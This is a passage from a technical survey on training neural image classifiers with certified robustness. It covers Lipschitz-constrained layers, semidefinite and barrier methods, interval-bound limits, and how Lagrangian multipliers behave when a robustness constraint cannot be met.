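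$$\|\Delta h\|^2=\|\Delta x\|^2-2\,\Delta r^\top TW\Delta x+\Delta r^\top TWW^\top T\Delta r.$$

A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input or in the opposite direction, so the middle term subtracts at least $2\,\Delta r^\top T\Delta r$. The condition on $T$ keeps the last term no larger than that amount, so $\|\Delta h\|\le\|\Delta x\|$. With a single input and a single weight $a$, the formula gives $T=2/a^2$, and the layer computes $-|x|$ if $a$ is positive and $|x|$ if it is negative, so its slope is 1 or −1 whatever the size of $a$.

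Both constructions guarantee the limit at every training step, apart from rounding errors, without a solver or rejected steps, but they restrict the architecture. Fazlyab and colleagues note that stacked layers can shrink differences between inputs more than necessary when the layers' true constants are below 1. According to Singla and colleagues, orthogonality in the last layer is also a problem because the weight vectors of all the classes must stay at right angles, so an update that helps one class forces changes to all the others. Singla and colleagues instead keep the vectors at length 1 but let their directions vary, and divide each margin by the distance between the two classes' vectors. For vectors at right angles this distance is $\sqrt2$, as in the original formula. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the change raised a 15-layer network's clean accuracy by 4.80 percentage points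 and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71 points.

Architectural limits also work in the maximum norm, as SortNet's lead over the IBP-based networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows.

### Semidefinite constraints

A semidefinite constraint bounds the whole network at once. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, build it from the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $\Delta v_i$ and its output by $\Delta h_i$, then $\Delta h_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta h_i)\ge0$. For a network with one hidden layer, the constraint requires non-negative numbers $t_i$ such that

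$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta h_i)$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, including combinations that no real input produces. Real changes make the right side zero or positive, so $\|\Delta f\|\le L\|\Delta x\|$. Both sides are quadratic, so the requirement amounts to saying that a certain matrix $M$ has no negative eigenvalues. The $t_i$ are inner multipliers, like those in the certificates of the second section, and any valid choice proves the bound. In the $|x|$ network, with $t_1=t_2=1$ and $L=1$, the left side exceeds the right by $(\Delta x-\Delta h_1+\Delta h_2)^2$, which is never negative. The constraint therefore gives the true constant of 1.

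To train under this constraint, Pauli and colleagues used a splitting method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). They keep two copies of the weights and repeat three steps:

1. Gradient descent lowers the training loss of the working copy, with a penalty for its distance from the second copy.
2. A solver moves the second copy as close as it can to the working copy, subject to the semidefinite constraint.
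3. A further set of multipliers, one for each weight, accumulates the remaining difference and pulls the copies together.

Only the second copy is guaranteed to satisfy the chosen limit after every solver step, so the designer has to deploy it instead of the working copy. There is no proof that the copies converge, because the training loss isn't convex. Pauli and colleagues fix the $t_i$ beforehand, which makes the bound looser than it could be.

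Their experiments used a variant that minimises the Lipschitz bound with a fixed weight instead of limiting it. On MNIST, the bound fell from 96.6 for an ordinary network to 8.74, while clean accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, brought the bound to 9.49 but reduced accuracy to 90.58%. Training a network with just 50 hidden units took 2,566 seconds with the semidefinite method, compared with 56 seconds for ordinary training.

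Two years later, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, replaced the solver with a barrier. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}-\sigma\log\det M,$$

where σ is a small positive number that can shrink during training. As the network approaches the limit, the determinant of $M$ approaches zero and the barrier term rises without bound. If $M$ were a single number $m$, the barrier would push it upwards with force $\sigma/m$. At σ = 0.01 this is 0.1 when $m=0.1$ and 10 when $m=0.001$. The force plays the role of a multiplier that grows near the limit, without a separate update rule.

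A barrier works only from inside the limit, so training must start from weights that satisfy it. Kervadec and colleagues note that such a starting point is hard to find for deep networks with constraints on their outputs. It is easy to find for a Lipschitz limit, because sufficiently small weights always satisfy the limit. After each step, the method checks the matrix by attempting a Cholesky factorisation, which exists only if all the eigenvalues are positive. Computing the gradient needs this factorisation anyway, so the check adds no computation. Steps must be small enough to stay inside the limit, and every network that passes the check has a valid bound. The method also trains the $t_i$ along with the weights and uses the many zero blocks in $M$ to speed up the calculation.

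ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, propose two further methods. Lip-Loop rewrites the semidefinite constraint so that a solver can search over the weights, the bound and the inner multipliers together, but its cost grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. RS-LMI replaces the large constraint with a condition on each layer and checks that condition only on a small random subspace. A penalty in the loss then discourages violations. On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% clean accuracy, RS-LMI 10.3 with 97.8%, and the barrier method 16.9 with 97.2%.

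RS-LMI gives up part of the guarantee to gain this speed. Its penalty can leave some violation at any step, and ul Abdeen and colleagues claim the bound only with high probability once training has converged. Even that claim is open to doubt, because the random subspace stays the same throughout training and misses some directions, so the weights could grow large in a direction that the penalty never measures. Computing each layer's exact norm after training would show whether this had happened. The layer conditions also certify only the product of the norms, which is 2 for the $|x|$ network.

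On larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues compared RS-LMI with GloRo, which penalises a bound based on the product of layer norms, and with LipDiff, which turns the semidefinite problem into an eigenvalue problem. The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives the margin needed to certify a Euclidean radius of 36/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Lipschitz bound | Time (s) | Memory (GB) | Margin needed |
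|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77 | 35.45 | 5,520 | 0.51 | 7.1 |
| | LipDiff | 80 | 14.82 | 2,777 | 60.05 | 3.0 |
| | RS-LMI | 83.13 | 13.58 | 1,102 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5 | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.28 | 39,000 |
| | LipDiff | 66 | 52,546 | 29,648 | 116.8 | 10,500 |
| | RS-LMI | 63 | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.41 | 13,100 |

RS-LMI is much faster than LipDiff and uses far less memory. But ul Abdeen and colleagues report no certified accuracy or margins, so the table doesn't show which network is most robust. On ImageNet, all three bounds are probably too loose to certify anything at this radius.

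### Penalising the bound instead

A penalty on the Lipschitz bound is easier to add to training than a hard limit. With a penalty, the final bound is known only after training, but it is just as valid for computing certificates.

In an early experiment, Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layer norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the region in which they could certify inputs. Stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region, on both training and test data. Adding layers helped little. The researchers attributed these limits to the product bound, which penalises a network that needs bends like those in $|x|$ for slope it doesn't have. In their tests, a tighter bound that treats both layers together gave better certificates.

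Fazlyab and colleagues' method, CRM, penalises small certified radii instead of a large constant. The penalty applies to each correctly classified input and falls as that input's certified radius grows. In 2023 they compared CRM with published results on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. SLL uses the kind of residual layers described above, AOL uses almost orthogonal layers, and LipConvnet is Singla and colleagues' orthogonal network.

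| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| GloRo (penalty) | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| LipConvnet-15 (built-in limit) | 76.39 | 62.96 |
| SLL, small (built-in limit) | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| AOL, medium (built-in limit) | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| CRM (penalty) | 74.82 | 64.16 |

The table shows that a penalty can match a built-in limit when the bound is tight enough, but it is not a controlled comparison of the two, because the networks differ in size and design. CRM's lead did not extend to TinyImageNet, where it certified 17.98% of inputs and GloRo certified 22.4%.

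A hard limit on $L$ brings no automatic advantage, because robustness depends on the ratio of margin to $L$ and the limit constrains only the denominator. For example, multiplying all the class scores by 10 multiplies both the margins and $L$ by 10, so every certified radius stays the same.

### Why the trade-off remains

Any non-negative limit on $L$ is feasible, because a network that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero. On ten equally common classes, such a network can have a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius, because it always predicts the same class. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't determine how many inputs the network classifies correctly with a large enough margin.

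The limit doesn't rule out large margins either. Huster and colleagues prove that, if inputs from two different classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ classifies them all correctly within any radius below $c/2$. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at a Euclidean distance of at least 4.58, which would allow a radius of about 2.3, sixteen times 36/255. But their function is built around the training images, and they expect it to do badly on new ones, so the practical difficulty is finding large margins that carry over to unseen inputs.

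With $L$ fixed, the loss function determines how training distributes the available margin. One important setting is the temperature $T$, which divides the scores before the loss turns them into probabilities. For two classes the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}/T})$. The table shows how strongly this loss pushes each input's margin upwards, relative to its push on a misclassified input with a margin of −0.2.

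| Margin | Push at T = 1 | Push at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.008 |

At $T=1$, training keeps enlarging margins that are already large, even if this leaves some hard inputs misclassified. At $T=0.1$, it concentrates on mistakes and near-mistakes, which favours clean accuracy over large certified radii. Dividing the scores by 0.1 has the same effect on the loss as raising the Lipschitz limit from 1 to 10. An ordinary network can scale up its scores by enlarging its weights, but when the limit is fixed, the trainer has to choose $T$.

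Singla and colleagues act on the margins directly. They observe that once cross-entropy is small, it barely rewards larger margins, even if the network could still produce them. Their certificate regularisation subtracts the certified radius from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}-w\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

In the two-class case at $T=1$, the cross-entropy gradient favouring a larger margin has a magnitude of only 0.007 when the margin is 5. With $w=0.1$, the new term adds 0.07 in the same direction. The term is zero for misclassified inputs, because an earlier version without this cut-off penalised mistakes so heavily that the radii of correctly classified inputs stayed small. The term requires the Lipschitz limit, because an ordinary network could make it arbitrarily large by scaling up its scores.

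Combined with a new activation function that generalises MaxMin, the regulariser raised the 15-layer network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by 5.81 percentage points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.29 points. Across the architectures tested, certified accuracy rose by at least 4.96 points and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.56. But $w$ is another fixed weight that the trainer has to find by trial.

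A limit on the verified loss could bring back an explicit robustness requirement. In a network with $L=1$, the guaranteed margin at radius ε is the clean margin minus $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so at ε = 36/255 it is about 0.2 lower. Computing cross-entropy from these guaranteed margins gives a verified loss, which an adaptive multiplier could hold at a level $b$. None of the methods in this section does this. Adding the limit would also mean that a feasible solution is no longer guaranteed, because a constant network meets the Lipschitz limit but not a demanding limit on the verified loss.

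## Why a robustness requirement may have no solution

Some choice of weights always satisfies a Lipschitz limit, but there may be none that satisfies a limit on the verified loss. Chamon and colleagues call a constrained learning problem infeasible if every choice of weights violates at least one limit. In that case, the verified loss stays above $b$ and an adaptive multiplier keeps rising. Both can also happen when a solution exists, as the cosine problem showed, so they don't prove that the problem is infeasible. The cause may be the data, the certificate, the loss that stands in for certified accuracy, a conflict with another limit, or the training itself. The results below concern certified robustness, except for a few figures for robustness that no verifier has proved.

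### Classes that lie too close together

No classifier can be certifiably robust on two inputs of different classes that are within 2ε of each other, where ε is the perturbation radius. For example, if ε is 0.2 and two one-dimensional inputs lie at 0 (class A) and 0.3 (class B), the point 0.15 is within ε of both. A classifier robust on both inputs would have to assign this point to both classes.

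It also puts a floor under the verified loss. At the shared point, the probabilities of the two classes add up to at most 1, so the two worst-case losses average at least $\ln 2$. If a data set of $N$ inputs contains $m$ conflicting pairs with no input in common, then for every classifier

$$\text{certified accuracy}\le 1-\frac mN,\qquad \text{average verified loss}\ge\frac{2m}{N}\ln 2.$$

Searching for conflicting pairs of images doesn't require training a network, and CIFAR-10 seems to have few. At radius 8/255, two images of different classes can conflict only if none of their colour values differ by more than 16/255. But 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from every image of another class in the Euclidean norm, so at least one of the 3072 colour values must differ by $4.58/\sqrt{3072}$ or more, which is about 21/255. Conflicts can therefore involve at most 5% of the images, far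 too few to explain certified accuracies of about 35%.

A finite sample can understate the overlap, because unseen images may lie closer together. It can also create a conflict that the full distribution doesn't have. Chamon and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate models. The better one meets both limits exactly on the full distribution but violates one of them on almost every finite sample. If it were the only candidate, the problem would have no solution on those samples.

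### Ceilings based on Bayes error

An upper limit on robust accuracy that covers unseen inputs has to be derived from the distribution of the data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes how perturbations add to this unavoidable error, because each prediction must also agree with those for neighbouring inputs.

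Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate the combined effect. They blur the distribution by moving each input uniformly at random within the perturbation radius, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, a synthetic set of two crescent-shaped classes, the Bayes error rises from 8.54% to 9.24% at radius 0.15. A classifier that is robust at an input classifies every randomly moved copy correctly, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the Bayes error of the blurred data, or 90.76% on Moons.

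Zhang and Sun's main formula gives a lower ceiling, 85.72%, and their certifiably trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the formula gives 67.49%. This figure is not a proven limit, but if it were, it would leave little room for progress beyond the 65.08% certified by AD-CERT.

One problem with the formula is that it appears to apply the perturbation twice. Suppose the classes form two narrow clusters around −1 and 1, and the radius is 0.8. A classifier that checks only the sign of the input is correct and stable on every example. Blurring spreads the positive class evenly from 0.2 to 1.8. The formula then counts the inputs from 0.2 to 0.6 as lost, because they lie within another 0.8 of the blurred negative class. That is a quarter of the positive class, and the negative class loses the same share, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75% where 100% is attainable.

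The other reason is that nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a small hill of probability on each sample and adds the hills together. If the hills are too wide, classes that are really separate will overlap in the estimate.

Results under attack also cast doubt on the ceiling, which should apply to any classifier's true robustness, whether or not a verifier can prove it. Mao and colleagues report an adversarially trained network that withstood a strong combination of attacks on 72.41% of test images at 2/255. Either stronger attacks would succeed on roughly another 5% of the test images, or the ceiling is too low.

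Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real image classes are well separated. They reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined. This disagreement shows that some labels are uncertain, but not how many images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other.

### What interval bounds can certify

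Even if a robust classifier exists, IBP may be unable to certify any network that computes it. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove an encouraging result. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\delta>0$. There is a ReLU network such that, for every box $B$ of inputs in the region, IBP's output interval $n^\#(B)$ satisfies

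$$[\,l+\delta,\;u-\delta\,]\;\subseteq\; n^\#(B)\;\subseteq\;[\,l-\delta,\;u+\delta\,],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$.

Two years later, the same three researchers published a result that seemed to suggest the opposite. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three inputs on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in the positive class and the outer two in the negative class. The perturbation regions touch at radius 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any size lets IBP certify all three inputs at every radius below 1.

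Suppose a network's output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. The output is then zero at both −1 and 1. When a network takes the same value at two inputs, the bounds that interval bound propagation (IBP) computes for some interval strictly between them provably contain that value. The bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore include zero, so IBP cannot certify the network at some radius below 1.

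The two theorems are compatible because the universal-approximation theorem allows a different network for each radius below 1, while the impossibility theorem rules out a single network that works for all of them. Let $f(x)=1-|x|$, which classifies the three inputs correctly. At radius 0.9, $f$ is at least 0.1 around the middle input and at most −0.1 around the outer ones. With δ = 0.05, the universal-approximation theorem supplies a network whose IBP bounds have the right sign in all three regions. At radius 0.99, δ would have to be below 0.01, which requires a different network. Certified training fixes ε in advance, so the impossibility theorem doesn't make its problem infeasible.

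On a finite training set, every positive $b$ is feasible if network size is unrestricted and inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. This follows from the building blocks of the 2019 proof, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. One of them is a small network, or bump, that outputs 1 throughout a chosen box and falls to 0 just outside it, with exact IBP bounds in both places. A larger network can combine bumps over the perturbation regions of all training inputs, with each class's score equal to the sum of its bumps. Because the classes are separated, each bump can fall to 0 before it reaches another class's regions, so IBP certifies the whole training set. Multiplying the scores by a large enough constant then brings the verified loss as close to zero as desired.

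This network would be useless in practice because it would need about a billion ReLUs for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and all its scores would be zero for new images outside the boxes. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) shows that there is no efficient general way to construct networks with accurate interval bounds.

A restricted architecture can make a requirement infeasible even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues place points two units apart with alternating classes and require a network with one hidden layer to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify such a network on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, however wide the layer is. At α = 0.5, for example, certification is impossible with nine or more points. A network with one hidden layer can still classify these points robustly, so the failure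 comes from the IBP certificate.

Tighter bounds remove only some of these limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) shows that the triangle relaxation is exact for some network that computes $|x|$, whereas IBP is not exact for any. With two inputs, however, even the triangle relaxation is not exact for any finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x,y)$. This result again concerns exact bounds on every box, which a certificate with margin to spare doesn't need.

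Running a complete verifier on the inputs that IBP leaves uncertified can show whether the certificate is the obstacle for a trained network. If the verifier proves enough of these inputs robust, the network meets the requirement and IBP was too loose. If it finds damaging perturbations for too many of them, the network isn't robust enough. Neither result shows what other networks could achieve.

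### When the loss limit is stricter than the requirement

A limit on verified loss can also be infeasible when the certified accuracy it stands for is attainable. Three reference values help in judging a limit for a ten-class problem:

| Limit $b$ | What it takes to meet it |
|---|---|
| 2.303 ($\ln 10$) or more | Nothing. A network with the same score for every class, whatever the input, has this loss at every radius |
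| 0.693 ($\ln 2$) | Possible without certifying any input, if the network rules out eight classes and always ties the correct class with one other |
| 0.277 | At least 60% certified accuracy, by the $b/\ln 2$ bound |

As the first section showed, a network can have the required certified accuracy and still exceed the loss limit from the $b/\ln 2$ bound. When classes overlap, no network may be able to meet that limit. Suppose 100 inputs consist of 20 conflicting pairs and 60 inputs that conflict with nothing. A classifier can be robust on one input from each pair and on the other 60, so 80% certified accuracy is attainable in principle. Guaranteeing it through the loss requires $b=0.2\ln 2\approx0.139$. But the two inputs in each pair have an average loss of at least $\ln 2$, and the pairs contain 40 of the 100 inputs, so the overall average is at least $0.4\ln 2\approx0.277$, which is above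 the limit.

Counting the held-out examples on which a network is certifiably correct can show whether a robustness requirement was wrongly judged infeasible. If the network reaches the required certified accuracy while its verified loss exceeds $b$, the limit $b$ was too strict.

### Clean and certified limits that conflict

Two limits can each be attainable alone but not together. Suppose the inputs from the first example are closer together, with class A at 0 and class B at 0.1, and the radius is still 0.2. A classifier with its boundary at 0.05 has 100% clean accuracy. A classifier that assigns everything up to 0.25 to class A is certifiably robust on the first input, which gives 50% certified accuracy. But certifying either input requires assigning its class to the whole region around it, including the other input, which is then misclassified, so no classifier can reach both 100% clean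 accuracy and 50% certified accuracy.

At the original distance of 0.3, a boundary at 0.25 classifies both inputs correctly and keeps the one at 0 stable. The conflict with clean accuracy therefore begins when inputs of different classes are within ε of each other, rather than within 2ε.

A designer might require 90% clean accuracy and 35% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each level is attainable on its own. Mao and colleagues reached 91.27% clean accuracy when they trained the architecture of their MTL-IBP network without a robustness term. However, none of the certified CIFAR-10 networks discussed so far comes near 90% clean accuracy. Few CIFAR-10 images have a close neighbour of another class, so the data do not prove that the combination is impossible.

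In principle, the Lagrangian can supply such a proof. Let ρ be the limit on clean loss $f$ and $b$ the limit on verified loss $g$. Any network that meets both satisfies $f+\lambda g\le\rho+\lambda b$ for every $\lambda\ge0$. The two limits are therefore incompatible if, for some λ,

$$\min_\theta\,[f(\theta)+\lambda g(\theta)]>\rho+\lambda b.$$

In the earlier example with networks A, B and C, the smallest weighted sum at λ = 0.5 was 0.95. Limits of 0.3 on clean loss and 0.8 on verified loss give $0.3+0.5\times0.8=0.7$, which is below 0.95, so no network can meet both. Limits of 0.45 and 1.1 are also incompatible, since A violates the second, while B and C violate the first. The duality gap prevents the weighted-sum test from detecting this conflict at any λ, because an equal mixture of A and C would meet both limits, with average losses of 0.4 and 1.1.

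Proving that the limits conflict requires the true minimum of the weighted sum, but for real networks gradient descent only finds a value at or above it. A designer can still check that each limit can be met alone and then map the trade-off curve between them. A curve drawn from trained networks is evidence of a conflict but does not prove one.

### When training misses a network that exists

Researchers can use synthetic data to distinguish failures of training from overlap, because they can design the data so that a robust classifier is known to exist. De Bartolomeis and colleagues placed two classes on concentric spheres 20 units apart and allowed perturbations of up to 5 units along a few random directions. A threshold on the distance from the centre is robust on every input. But training on Wong and Kolter's bound still gave up to 45 percentage points more robust error than adversarial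 training of a network with the same architecture. The researchers measured this error by searching along each direction, so the networks differed in actual robustness, not just in what a verifier could prove.

The training loss can keep gradient descent from finding a good solution. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST architecture at radius 0.3 with five bounds. They measured each bound's tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

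| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, produced the best network, with 86.8% of inputs certified. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter bound would never do worse. The hBox bound, which tracks dependencies that IBP ignores, is strictly tighter than IBP, so it can certify at least 86.8% of inputs for the IBP-trained network. A designer who required 85% and trained only with hBox might conclude that the requirement was infeasible, although the IBP-trained network meets it.

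"On the Paradox of Certified Training" attributes the paradox to two properties of the training loss. The first is discontinuity, which affects hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R). CROWN, for example, bounds an unstable ReLU from below by zero if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and by the input otherwise. For a range from −1 to 1, it uses zero. If a small weight change raises the upper end to 1.01, it switches to the input, and the lowest value of the bound drops from 0 to −1. The gradient before the switch does not reflect this drop. The second property is sensitivity, which means that the bound changes in a strongly non-linear way with small weight changes. IBP's loss is continuous and much less sensitive.

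The paradox has exceptions. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that training with tighter bounds produced better networks for Euclidean perturbations, and also for small radii in the maximum norm. Wong and Kolter's bound performed best among the bounds tested on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. A failed run with one bound is therefore a reason to try another, whether tighter or looser.

Architecture and tuning also matter. None of the five MNIST networks in the table reaches 90% certified accuracy, but Mao and colleagues certified 93.80% at the same radius with a different IBP-trained network and a complete verifier. SortNet's lead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is another example.

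Training can prove that a limit is feasible by producing a network that meets it, but repeated failures don't prove that the limit is infeasible. If training on the verified loss alone reaches an average of 0.9, every limit of 0.9 or higher is feasible for that architecture on the same data. Lower limits may or may not be feasible, unless a lower bound on the loss, such as the one from conflicting pairs, rules them out.

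## Training when the constraint cannot be met

If no network meets the limit on verified loss, an adaptive multiplier keeps rising, and the robustness term gradually dominates the clean loss. A trainer can cap the multiplier, allow violations but penalise them, or first find out how low the verified loss can go. None of the experiments in this section involves certified robustness. Two test robustness to random noise or transformed images, and the rest don't concern input robustness.

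### A multiplier that never settles

The quadratic example minimises $(\theta-2)^2$ subject to $\theta^2\le b$, and the Lagrangian is smallest at $\theta=2/(1+\lambda)$. At $b=0$ the only feasible point is $\theta=0$, where the objective is 4. No finite multiplier gives this solution, because $2/(1+\lambda)$ is never zero. With η = 0.5 and exact minimisation over θ, λ rises more slowly as the violation shrinks, reaching about 17 after 1,000 updates and about 181 after a million.

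At $b=-0.1$, no θ satisfies the constraint, because a square cannot be negative. The violation $\theta^2+0.1$ is always above 0.1, so λ rises by more than 0.05 at every update and exceeds 58 after 1,000 updates. θ tends to 0 and the objective tends to 4, its worst value for θ between 0 and 2.

In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) warn that such growth in λ can make training numerically unstable. In the quadratic example, the Lagrangian's second derivative is $2(1+\lambda)$, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 diverges once λ passes 99. At $b=-0.1$, λ reaches 99 after about 1,800 updates. An optimiser that rescales its gradients, such as Adam, may avoid the divergence, but the clean loss's share of the total weight still shrinks, falling below 2% by λ = 58.

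### The risk of a near-constant network

In robust training, the counterpart of θ = 0 is a network that gives nearly the same scores to every input. In the previous section's example, the class A input is at 0, the class B input is at 0.1 and the radius is 0.2. The two perturbation regions overlap from −0.1 to 0.2, and both inputs lie in the overlap. The average worst-case loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so a limit of 0.5 is infeasible. Reaching this minimum requires a probability of 1/2 for both classes throughout the overlap. As λ grows, training moves towards a classifier that does this, which certifies neither input and has a clean loss of 0.69. Without the constraint, the clean loss could be close to zero.

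Few CIFAR-10 images conflict like this, but optimisation could still lead to a network with constant scores. With ten classes, such a network has a verified loss of 2.30. An untrained deep network can have a far higher verified loss, and shrinking its weights is a quick way to lower it. If λ is already large, the clean loss may then be too weak to move the network away from constant scores.

Such a collapse is a plausible risk but not a documented result. Researchers have often trained IBP networks at κ = 0, which corresponds to an infinite multiplier, while gradually raising the radius, and the networks did not become constant. Clean and verified losses that both stay near 2.30 would be a warning sign of collapse.

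### Why a growing multiplier is not proof

The Lagrangian can prove that a problem is infeasible, but the proof depends on its minimum value rather than on the size of λ. For any λ, the minimum over θ is a lower bound on the objective of every feasible point. If θ must lie between 0 and 2, the objective never exceeds 4. At $b=-0.1$ the minimum is

$$\frac{4\lambda}{1+\lambda}+0.1\lambda,$$

which passes 4 when λ reaches about 5.8, so there can be no feasible point. At $b=0$ the last term disappears and the minimum stays below 4 however large λ becomes.

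This proof isn't possible for a neural network, because nobody knows the true minimum. The multiplier λ may be growing only because training is stuck, as in the cosine problem. A violation that levels off well above zero is better evidence that the constraint cannot be met than a large λ is, especially if it levels off this way across several seeds, bounds and architectures.

### Tightening the requirement gradually

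A schedule can make a solution easier to find by lowering $b$ in steps, or by raising ε from zero as certified training already does. In the quadratic example, the right multiplier is 0 at $b=4$, 1 at $b=1$ and 19 at $b=0.01$. If $b$ falls slowly, λ can follow these values without first accumulating large violations. Once $b$ drops below zero, however, the problem is infeasible and λ grows as before, whatever the schedule.

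If a trainer lowers the limit $b$ only after the network has met its current value, the last value met is known to be attainable. The trainer can raise the radius in the same way. If the network meets the limit only up to a radius of 0.15, a designer who wanted 0.2 could accept 0.15 and state the weaker guarantee.

### Capping the multiplier

The simplest safeguard is to stop λ at some maximum $c$. This amounts to letting the network exceed the limit by an amount $u$, called slack, at a price of $c$ per unit. With $f$ for the clean loss and $g$ for the verified loss, the problem with slack is

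$$\min_{\theta,\;u\ge0}\;f(\theta)+c\,u\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta)\le b+u,$$

and its Lagrangian is

$$f+\lambda(g-b)+(c-\lambda)u.$$

If λ is above $c$, increasing $u$ lowers this expression without limit, so the maximum over λ is never at such a value. If λ is below $c$, the best $u$ is zero and the original Lagrangian remains. At λ = $c$ the last term vanishes, so $u$ can be as large as the violation requires. The dual of the slack problem is therefore the original dual with λ kept between 0 and $c$. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for problems with a separate constraint on every example. Capping λ at $c$ and penalising slack at rate $c$ give the same solution for convex problems like the quadratic example, but the solutions can differ for neural networks because of a duality gap.

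With a cap of 3 and $b=-0.1$, λ stops at 3, which gives $\theta=0.5$, a violation of 0.35 and an objective of 2.25. The same cap has no effect at $b=1$, because λ settles at 1 and $\theta^2$ equals the limit. But a cap that is too low can make training miss a limit it could have met. At $b=0.25$, λ must reach 3 to meet the limit. If the cap is 1, $\theta^2$ ends at 1, which is 0.75 above the limit.

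Capping the multipliers can also help a network generalise. In *Everywhere Learning*, an example's multiplier measures how strongly the solution depends on that example, relative to how likely the example is to appear in a sample. Very large multipliers therefore indicate rare cases that a finite data set may miss. If sample averages are accurate to within $\zeta_0$ for the objective and $\zeta$ for the constrained loss, the theorem bounds the sampling error of the capped problem by $2\zeta_0+c\,\zeta$, where $c$ is the cap. With $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ both at 0.01, the bound is 0.033 for a cap of 1.3 and 0.52 for a cap of 50. Boero and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a polynomial to noisy points from a sine wave, with a limit on the error at each point. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed the limit at a small fraction of the points and gave a smoother curve that fitted new data better.

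### A price that rises with the violation

Slack can instead have a quadratic cost, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$, so that small violations are cheap and large ones expensive. (This β is unrelated to the ones in earlier sections.) The part of the Lagrangian that depends on $u$ is then $\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2-\lambda u$, which is smallest at

$$u=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The multiplier now responds to the violation beyond the slack, and its update becomes

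$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\big(1-\tfrac{\eta}{\beta}\big)\lambda+\eta\,(g-b)\Big).$$

Each update first shrinks λ slightly, so old violations fade from its value. λ stops rising when it equals β times the current violation. For the infeasible limit $b=-0.1$, the results are:

| β | λ | θ² | Violation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.33 |
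| 100 | 12.3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 3.42 |
| Limit as β grows | no finite value | 0 | 0.10 | 4 |

The quadratic cost makes the network exceed even an attainable limit whenever λ is positive, because $u=\lambda/\beta$. At $b=1$ and β = 10, for example, $\theta^2$ settles at about 1.09 instead of 1. A high enough cap avoids this problem.

Adding slack also doesn't remove the difficulty caused by a bulge in the trade-off curve. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6, the relaxed problem has no local minimum between the endpoints unless β is above about 6.5, more than three times the coefficient the augmented Lagrangian requires. With a smaller β, the objective plus the slack penalty keeps falling as $x$ grows, so minimising it leads to $x=\pi/2$ and a violation of 0.4, even though the limit can be met.

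### Balancing gain against cost

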